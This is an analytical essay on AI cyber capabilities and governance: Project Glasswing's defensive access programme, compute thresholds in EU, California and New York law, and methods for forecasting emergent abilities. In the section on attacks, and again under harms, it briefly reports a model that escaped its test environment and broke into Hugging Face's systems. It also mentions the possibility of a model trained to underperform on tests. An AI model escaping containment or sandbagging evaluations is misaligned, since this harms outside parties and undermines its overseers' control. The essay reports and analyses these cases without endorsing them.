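Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the company's defensive programme. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The terms allowed only security work. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It monitored the partners' use but did not block risky requests, since a defender may need to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious. *Mythos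 and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, calls this arrangement differential access. The aim is to bring T_d forward for defenders and delay T_a for attackers.

According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations to the project in June. They are in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water or healthcare. In October, Anthropic moved the original partners into a wider scheme that has three levels of access and is open to qualified security professionals.

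Anthropic expected the head start to be short. In April it estimated that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). By June it had lowered the upper estimate to 12 months.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times. The maintainers have patched both. By late May, the programme's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also helped a bank stop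 a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Public records show the same surge. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations, and the number exceeded its 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Some of this increase may be due to the $100 million of free use, which let organisations search much harder than before. They might have found many of the same flaws with older models. In curl, a heavily audited tool for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one more confirmed flaw, of low severity, after the maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

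Fixing the flaws has been much slower. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws it rated high or critical. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of them and judged 91% to be real and 62% to be as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

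The backlog was still there after nearly five months. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) of the security company VulnCheck compared Anthropic's public figures with its list of disclosed flaws. Of 26,153 findings of all severities, the list showed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic's dashboard also showed 421 patched flaws, about twice as many as the list. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, on the blog Schneier on Security, the security specialist Bruce Schneier objected that the company was asking people to trust data that it would not release in detail.

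These counts understate the benefit, because they evidently leave out most of what partners fix in their own products. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone outnumber the 202 on the list. Companies that can change their own code have moved much faster than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's code-scanning service patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. So far the benefit has depended at least as much on how many people are available to check and fix flaws as on how strong the model is.

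### Attacks and the arrival of open-weight models

AI-run attacks had begun before Mythos Preview. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) lists three cases. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely. In July 2026 a model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August suspected Chinese state hackers reportedly used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits if the threat appears large. Still, the incidents show that such attacks now happen outside simulations.

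It is harder to show that April's jump in ability caused more damage. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, matching the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. Epoch AI notes that sceptics pointed out that no catastrophe followed its launch. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, urged organisations to prepare for AI models specialised for cyber attacks within months, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks*.

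A wave of critical flaws in widely used software, including one known as PHP2Shell, came to light in October, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, describes it as the point when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. Security teams were strained, but Lambert thought the system seemed to be working. A disclosed flaw isn't an attack, and a successful defensive programme would also lead to more disclosures.

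Open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones. In July, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI regards this lag as time for defenders to prepare. Refusals by open-weight models offer little protection once that time has run out. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused a task but would do it if the tester tried again.

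In November the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new ranges with stronger defences. Neither model completed the hardest range. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful simulated attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Since Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, the first Glasswing partners had at most about seven months before anyone could download something comparable. That was enough time to report and patch any single flaw and distribute the fix, but not to clear Anthropic's open-source backlog.

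### The case for resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this emphasis on the model is a mistake. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the effects of AI depend on how people adopt it and defend against it, more than on what a model can do in a test. Economic benefits arrive slowly because organisations have to build products and change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that attackers can skip most of that, so for misuse they look at the balance between attack and defence. They therefore argue that governments should put resilience first, meaning a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

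In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a request for a persuasive email can look the same to a model whether the sender is advertising a product or trying to steal a password. Safeguards inside the model will therefore either block honest users or miss dishonest ones, so the main defences have to be email filters, browser warnings and staff training. They also doubt that anyone can reliably identify the risks of AI before people use it, which directly challenges testing before release.

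Another argument against restriction is that it fails easily. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and a country that relies on keeping them scarce will be unprepared when weights leak or training becomes cheaper. Restriction can also keep powerful tools from defenders. Fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks, have for years found certain flaws better than any human can. They are free to download, and defenders have benefited greatly from them.

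*Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), which returns to the subject after Glasswing, argues that restriction can gain a few months at most. A government that wanted more time would have to control open-weight models and perhaps license each release. The paper acknowledges that tests before release, done well, could give defenders more time, and it calls Glasswing important but insufficient. It also acknowledges that the early internet was painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Its priority is to help schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which have the weakest defences.

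The arrival of Kimi K3.1 Pro supports their estimate of a few months, and the patching backlog supports their view of where money is most needed. The comparison with fuzzers is weaker. A fuzzer finds a way to make a program fail, but somebody with rare skills usually has to turn that failure into an attack. Mythos Preview improved most clearly at this second stage. Building exploits also helps defenders by showing which flaws are real and urgent, but they still have to fix every serious flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works.

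Testing before release can also be part of resilience. Anthropic's tests gave it a reason to contact software makers before the ability spread, and those companies used the time to fix their products. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, defenders would have had the same tool but no head start. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly object to governments using emergency powers or restricting companies that have done no harm themselves, and those objections don't apply to a company's own decision to delay a release.

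### Which harms each approach fits

A delay of a few months helps most where a small number of organisations can protect many people. A browser maker or cloud company can find and fix flaws in its own code and send the update to most of its users within that time. Smaller organisations with old equipment can't adapt that quickly, so a delay helps them only if somebody also pays for upgrades, backups and staff. These would be worth having even if AI made no further progress.

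Release gates do little about phishing and ordinary fraud. These crimes rely on abilities that models already on sale have, such as writing a convincing email, and that millions of people use honestly. Filters and payment checks are a better defence, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

An attacker who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not AI is involved. But protecting people from a pathogen is slower than patching software, because a vaccine takes time to develop and distribute. Giving defenders the model first would also help less than it does in cybersecurity, where the search that finds a flaw often points to the repair. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through every stage of making a biological weapon, the case for withholding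 it would be much stronger than in cybersecurity, even if the delay lasted only months.

A capability jump can cause harm before a model is released. The model that broke into Hugging Face was still in a test environment, so restricting customers' access would not have stopped it, and Hugging Face had no reason to expect an attack from that source. Preventing such harm requires secure test environments and checks before staff first use a model. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's behaviour before allowing widespread internal use.

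## Training compute as a measure of risk

Checks before a model's first use have to be planned before anyone knows what the model can do, so regulators need an early warning sign, and several laws use training compute. A common justification is that scale multiplies risk, but "scale" can mean the size of the training run, the number of people and programs using the model, or the computing time spent on each task, and each affects risk differently.

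### Where scale enters expected harm

For a single kind of harm, such as an attack on a power grid, a simple formula separates the parts:

expected harm = P(dangerous ability) × P(misuse or failure, given the ability) × damage

P stands for probability, and the damage is the average loss if misuse or failure happens.

Training compute mainly affects the probability that a model has a dangerous ability. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed published test results and found that model size predicts scores very strongly. Statistical methods meant to pick out separate abilities mostly measured the number of parameters instead. These were general tests, and dangerous abilities may not follow the same pattern. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and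 capabilities with risk. Each correlation is imperfect, so they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk, although they support its use in law.

Extra compute can raise expected harm by making an ability more likely, but the possible increase is limited because a probability cannot exceed 1. "Multiplier" is therefore the wrong word for this effect. If ten times the compute raises the chance of an ability from 1% to 5%, expected harm rises fivefold. If the chance is already 80%, extra compute can raise expected harm by at most a quarter in this way. Once testers have seen the model use the ability, the model's training compute adds almost nothing to what they know.

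The probability of misuse rises with the number of users. If each user independently has a one-in-10-million chance of causing a serious incident, the chance of at least one incident is about 10% with a million users and 63% with 10 million, and with 100 million an incident is almost certain. The expected number of incidents rises in proportion to the number of users, from 0.1 to 1 to 10, so "multiplier" is an accurate term for their effect on misuse. It is less accurate for accidents, because copies of a model share the same flaws and may all fail at once. Training compute also affects risk indirectly, since people use more capable models more widely and for more important work. But such models also make fewer mistakes, and Heim and Koessler found no data to show which effect is larger.

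Using more computing time per task can raise both the probability that a model shows a capability and the damage that capability can do. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times more tokens. Each successful simulated attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $42, so $42,000 would pay for about 1,000 of them. Damage can therefore grow almost in proportion to the attacker's budget until the attacker runs out of vulnerable targets.

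### Estimating and checking the number

Training compute is a weak measure of danger, but it has practical advantages that better measures lack. A developer can estimate it before training from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens, and has to do so anyway to budget for chips. The developer can then tighten security before there are any weights to steal. Cloud companies can check the estimate against their own records without seeing the training data or the model's design. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high enough regulatory threshold exempts universities and small firms. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that computing time costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for 10^26. They assumed a low rental price and excluded the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

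By the usual 6ND estimate, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

An auditor can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, training the example model would take 16,000 chips about 12 weeks, or longer in practice because chips seldom reach full speed. If the developer had been billed for several times as much chip time, the auditor would have reason to ask what else it had trained.

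The two sides can still disagree about what to count. Many models now have a "mixture of experts" design, which sends each token through only some of the parameters. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, training would take 3.6 × 10^24 operations, a tenth of the original figure. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objected that policies at the time did not specify how to count such models or whether to add up the compute of several models that work together.

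The formula also leaves out post-training, since it covers only pretraining. Heim and Koessler recommended excluding post-training from the legal count because fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total. That advice is now outdated because, according to Goemans and colleagues, post-training has used more and more resources since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. A developer that relies on the formula alone could now report a figure that is much too low.

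### What the legal lines trigger

The example model would be above the European Union's line but below those of California and New York.

| Law | Line | What crossing it triggers | Extra duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | No separate tier based on revenue |
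| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | The developer must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents | With revenue above $500 million, it must publish and follow a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California, with the same revenue line |

In the EU, a model is presumed to pose "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, including those used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. A provider can argue that its model does not pose such a risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing one, using criteria such as its data and number of users. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but *Beyond Training* (2026), a September paper on governing AI after training, still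 gives 10^25 as the current threshold. The amendments postponed rules for certain high-risk uses of AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

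California's count also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to take past the compute threshold, according to the text of *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. But it narrowed the bill before passing it, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. Legislators excluded models below the compute threshold, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers.

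New York's original RAISE Act was broader. It defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. It also covered distilled models if the computing for each cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The final version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops both spending tests and copies California's definitions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

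Dropping the rule on distilled models means a developer could stay far below 10^26 operations and still come close to the performance of a model above that threshold. Distillation can give a small model much of a larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Hooker concluded that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Policymakers set thresholds at 10^25 and 10^26 without justifying those numbers. Justifying them would require forecasting which dangerous abilities appear at which scale, and researchers do this poorly. The evidence on emergence supports this objection. GPT-3 and LaMDA began to improve at arithmetic at different amounts of compute, both well below today's legal thresholds, so capability jumps can occur below 10^25.

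Hooker also points to small models that do better than large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats BLOOM, which has 176 billion. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker attributes these gains to better data, fine-tuning and other improvements in method.

Comparisons in which a small model outperforms a larger one are weaker evidence against compute as a measure of risk than they seem, because they define size by parameter count. Under the 6ND rule (six FLOP per parameter per training token), a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while one with 176 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens uses 4.2 × 10^23. The smaller model would have had more training compute, so its better scores would not be surprising. A fair test would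 compare models with the same training compute. It would still show the gains from better methods, but some of the apparent advantage of small models would disappear.

Hooker's example from biology more directly challenges the use of training compute as a measure of risk. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. At least one model soon exceeded this threshold by a factor of six, but it did not seem clearly riskier than earlier models. Developers could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training set. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter model, could already work with biological sequences even though they did not make up most of its training data.

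Heim and Koessler answer that a compute threshold should only select models for closer examination. They want it to give governments an early view of new models and to make companies spend money on understanding the risks. Test results would then determine which safeguards a model needs. A developer might take precautions such as stronger security as soon as its model crosses the threshold, but it could drop them if tests showed they were unnecessary. The cruder the measure, the less it should cost to comply with the duties it triggers. Regulators in other fields use a similar approach. For example, EU law requires any online platform with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks it poses to society, whatever its content.

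This is a good answer to the complaint that a compute threshold catches harmless models, because their developers only have to notify and test. It doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which don't get the closer look. The EU can classify those models only if somebody notices what they can do.

The two sides also disagree about how easily developers could evade a compute threshold. Heim and Koessler think it will be hard, since using less compute with the same methods makes a model less capable. That is true of a large cut, but a company planning to use 1.05 × 10^26 operations could trim its run to 9.9 × 10^25 and lose very little capability. Regulators can expect some developers to stop just short of any fixed threshold.

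### How a fixed line ages

Algorithmic efficiency is the performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. It rises as researchers improve training methods and the design of models. If it rises by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for the same performance after t years is:

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

Suppose that g is 3. Two years later, a developer could match the example model with 3.6 × 10^25 / 9 = 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The original model was well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a new model with the same capabilities would be below it. The required compute would fall below the threshold after about 14 months. For a model that would have needed 10^26 FLOP at the start, this could happen in just over two years.

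The cost of matching a model's capabilities falls even faster than the amount of computing needed. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing for the original model would cost about $25 million, and the computing for an equally capable model two years later would cost $2.8 million. Heim and Koessler also report that the computing power a dollar buys in machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. That would lower the later model's cost to roughly $1.4 million, which many more companies and research groups could afford.

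A regulator could keep lowering the compute threshold to track a fixed level of capability, but it would then cover more and more small developers. A fixed threshold also covers more models over time, because the largest training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and still miss efficient ones that are just as capable.

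Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold depends partly on how well society has adapted. Heim and Koessler suggest that a threshold may need to rise if researchers learn that the models it covers are fairly safe, or if people become better at dealing with the risks. Gains in training efficiency alone would be a reason to lower it. A model that can find flaws in browsers, for instance, is less dangerous after the browser makers have fixed them, even though its abilities haven't changed.

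Some proposals would adjust the threshold automatically. Hooker prefers a rule that covers the top 5 to 10% of models, ranked by an index of several measures. Heim and Koessler mention setting the threshold at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest model. Both rules would keep regulators focused on the leading developers, whose models are most likely to show new abilities first. But a relative rule can stop covering a model once more powerful models are released, even if the older model can still help a novice make a weapon.

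### Gains from outside the trained model

Even a perfectly adjusted line would measure only what happens in training. Non-model gains are improvements in what a system can do that come from elsewhere. Goemans and colleagues describe three main kinds:

- Inference gain comes from more computing time per task. A model can reason for longer, or produce many answers and choose the best.
- Systems gain comes from what people build around or add to the model, such as tools, long instructions, fine-tuning for a narrow job, or programs that coordinate several copies. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw.
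- Asset gain comes from resources that the developer doesn't have, such as a government's secret list of software flaws or unpublished data on pathogens.

They expect further gains if models control robots, keep learning after release or interact with one another in large numbers.

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold, could perform on some tasks like one trained with 10^26. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data helped as much as a thousandfold increase in compute would, though a gain that large on one task may not carry over to others.

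These gains can undermine testing before release in three ways. In an elicitation failure, the developer cannot predict what users will get the model to do. In a mitigation failure, the developer finds a dangerous ability but cannot make it safe, for example because users can get round its filters. The third problem, overhang cost, is the harm that can result from missing a capability overhang, which is an ability that a model has but nobody has yet drawn out. This harm grows as the hidden abilities become more dangerous.

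Goemans and colleagues worry most about elicitation failure. Building and testing a good system costs far less than training a leading model, and once somebody publishes the method, anyone can copy it.

*Beyond Training* points out that no existing compute regime imposes duties based on the computing used after training. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. Such a company could therefore make another developer's model far better at hacking without having to publish a report on it under that law.

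One objection is that the trained model still limits what later improvements can achieve. Big Sleep and many other impressive systems were built on models at or near the frontier. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that improvements after training were unlikely to let a model catch up with one trained with orders of magnitude more compute, partly because some techniques work best on large models. If so, training compute can still rank models fairly well. Goemans and colleagues accept that the best models will probably remain ahead, but point out that more people will be able to do dangerous things as weaker models improve.

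For a regulator, a model's absolute level of capability matters more than its ranking, because an attacker doesn't need the world's best model if one trained with less compute has become good enough. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the compute threshold about ten times lower to allow for future improvements. A regulator worried about what today's models can do at 10^26 FLOP would therefore start checking at 10^25. This allows for a tenfold gain, but not for the twentyfold gain at the top of the estimates.

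Goemans and colleagues want some duties to apply to companies other than the model's developer. Companies that build unusually capable systems would test them, and cloud providers might watch for suspicious patterns of computing. Most of the group works at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies shared these responsibilities. The researchers admit that cloud monitoring faces serious legal, technical and commercial obstacles. For example, a provider might struggle to tell an attacker's long search for software flaws from a defender's.

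### Other possible triggers

Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, but they require a model that is at least partly trained. They also cost more, and a developer could choose easy tests or train its model to underperform. Heim and Koessler therefore see them as a second stage, for models first selected by their training compute.

Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, would correct for ageing. The later model, trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, would count as 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as the earlier model it matches. But it is hard to decide when two models match. If regulators compare losses, they can miss a jump in a particular ability. If they compare scores on a test of that ability, the scores may jump, and developers can manipulate them. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now, although companies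 can use it internally to decide when to test.

Revenue is easy to audit, and a revenue threshold spares small firms costly duties, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A new company could raise billions from investors and train a model above 10^26 operations while having almost no sales. In California it would have to publish basic facts about the model, but not a safety framework or the results of its risk assessments. Those duties would begin only in the year after its revenue, or its corporate group's, passed $500 million.

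Another approach is to regulate the developer as a whole. This could cover internal use and improvements made outside training, and a company could not avoid it by splitting its budget among several runs just below a compute threshold. New York's original test of total spending on computing would have partly taken this approach. But the regulator still needs a way to choose which companies to cover, and it has little power over an anonymous group that modifies published weights. Goemans and colleagues also warn that licensing could protect established companies from competition, and that internal safety rules can turn into box-ticking.

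Training compute remains the best available measure for deciding which planned models to examine, provided that regulators can also identify capable models that fall below the compute threshold. They could, for example, ask for tests of any model that scores close to the leading models on public benchmarks, however little compute it used. The AI Act already gives the EU the legal basis for this, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

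*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California must still decide, among other things, which companies to cover in applying SB 53. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law applies to them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute over capability tests, but they don't include how many dangerous models the rule would miss.

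## Predicting an ability from smaller models

Training compute can help a regulator choose which planned models to examine, but a developer preparing safeguards needs to know what the new model will be able to do. Developers usually estimate this by measuring smaller or earlier models and extrapolating. This works best when those models can already do a little of the task, so it is least reliable for the abilities that would be most surprising.

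### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts that became the standard example. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, OpenAI predicted the loss that the finished model would have on a large body of the company's own computer code, which was not in the training data. It fitted a curve to smaller models trained in the same way, none of which had used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

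L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute, and a, b and c come from the fit. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI made the prediction without using any results from the GPT-4 run, and it was very close to the final loss.

The other forecast concerned an ability. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI found that pass rates roughly followed another power law:

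−(average of ln pass rate) = αC^(−k)

If k were 0.1, for example, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve the left-hand side. If it fell from 2 to 1, the typical pass rate would rise from 13.5% to 37%.

OpenAI recorded its predictions before training ended. It had sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and most of the others were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

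OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its groups. To fit the curve, it needed every small model's pass rate on every problem, and very low pass rates are hard to measure. A model that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts will probably not succeed at all in 10,000. OpenAI could therefore forecast how much better GPT-4 would be at problems that small models sometimes solved, but not whether it would solve problems that they never had. Emergent capabilities usually involve problems that small models never solved.

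OpenAI also reported a trend that reversed. In the Hindsight Neglect test, a model judges whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of the outcome. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so extending that trend would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, but it did better than they had. OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat either forecast.

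### Predicting hard tasks from simple tests

Few researchers can afford to train a series of models for a forecast. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used models that other groups had already published. They measured ability from test scores rather than compute, because compute is a poor guide to ability across model families.

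Researchers collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. Three combinations accounted for about 97% of the variation. The main one, a measure of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%, while the others gave extra weight to reasoning and programming. Within each family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, though the slope varied between families.

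The last step relates these three measures to a harder task. In its usual form, the fitted curve is:

score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x = β·S + α

S is the model's three ability measures, β is the weight given to each, and α is a constant. The curve is S-shaped, so steady progress on simple tests can produce what looks like a jump on a hard one. If x starts at −4 and rises by 2 with each generation of models, the score goes from 2% to 12%, then 50%, then 88%. Errors in x also change the predicted score most in the middle of the curve. A forecaster who expects x to be 0, give or take 1, can only predict a score between 27% and 73%.

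Ruan and colleagues fitted their curves to 47 weaker models, trained with up to 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and tested them on 30 stronger ones. The tests included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the compute limit to a quarter of that amount because many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores. The forecasts were accurate, and much better than forecasts based on compute or model size.

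They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions for the emergent tasks held up, but those for mathematical word problems answered without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off. On two tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the method predicted GPT-4's score from models that did much worse. In a later check that held out more of the strongest agents, the method somewhat underestimated their scores.

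The forecast starts from a model's scores on simple tests, so a developer planning a new model would first have to predict those scores from compute, which adds another source of error. Once training has begun, the developer could run the simple tests on a snapshot and use the results to estimate how the model would do on agent tests, which cost much more to run. The simple scores would be misleading if test questions had leaked into the training data. Fitting the forecast also requires at least some models that do slightly better than chance on the hard task.

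In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) started from a new model's release date, so they didn't need its scores. They used the date to predict the model's rating in comparisons judged by people, and that rating to predict its score as an agent. They chose this approach after testing six methods on the past results of 38 models. The chosen method left out recent gains from using more computing time per task, so they warned that its forecasts might be too low.

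### Fine-tuning models to reveal an ability early

An S-shaped curve is little help if every existing model is still guessing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, worked on this harder case. Like Du and colleagues, they assumed that scores stay flat until pretraining loss falls below a threshold:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and A is how steeply they rise after that. The aim is to find E using only models that have not reached it.

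The method depends on a simple observation. If researchers fine-tune weak models on examples of the task, scores begin to rise at a higher loss, which means in less capable models. The more examples they use, the earlier the rise begins. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned snapshots of one model on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted a formula for how the threshold moves:

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C

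Here k, α and C are constants from the fit, and C does not stand for compute. The forecaster then sets D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate the loss at which a model would begin to show the ability without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to snapshots of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against the 7-billion and 13-billion versions. The four tests covered exam questions, mathematical word problems, common sense and grammar. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the true threshold, in units of loss. They then removed the later snapshots to see how early the method would have worked. For exam questions, it could predict the threshold from models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to pass it. The figure was 3.9 for word problems, 2.3 for grammar and 1.9 for common sense.

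Snell and colleagues also tried a harder programming test, APPS, on which the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger Llama 2 model to check this against. The predicted threshold was a loss only about 0.15 lower than that of the 70-billion-parameter model. By the same conversion between loss and model size, an error of 0.1 in the predicted loss, which they would count as a success, would make the estimate of the required model size wrong by a factor of roughly three.

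A reach of two to four times is far less than the thousandfold reach of OpenAI's coding forecast, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge. But OpenAI was predicting further progress on problems that small models could sometimes solve, which is much easier than predicting when progress will start. Fine-tuning also requires worked examples, which may not exist for a dangerous task and which a developer may not want to create. Fine-tuning may help less with agents, which have to combine many skills.

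### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

One suggestion in the dispute over whether emergent abilities are a mirage was that smoother scoring would make progress predictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that smoother scoring is not enough for multiple-choice tests. They measured how closely each intermediate result in the calculation of a score tracked training compute, across five model families and a dozen well-known tests.

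The calculation starts with the log probability that the model gives to the correct option, out of everything it might have written. On a set of difficult science questions, this number correlated strongly with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. The next step compares the correct option with the others on the list:

relative probability = p(correct) / sum of p over all listed options

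After this step, only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation that strong. The final step, which marks the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability, weakened the correlation further.

Even an exact forecast of the probability a model gives the correct answer is not enough to predict whether it will get a multiple-choice question right. The result also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 0.4. If it divides the other 0.6 equally, each wrong answer gets 0.2 and the model is right, but if it gives the whole 0.6 to one wrong answer, the model is wrong.

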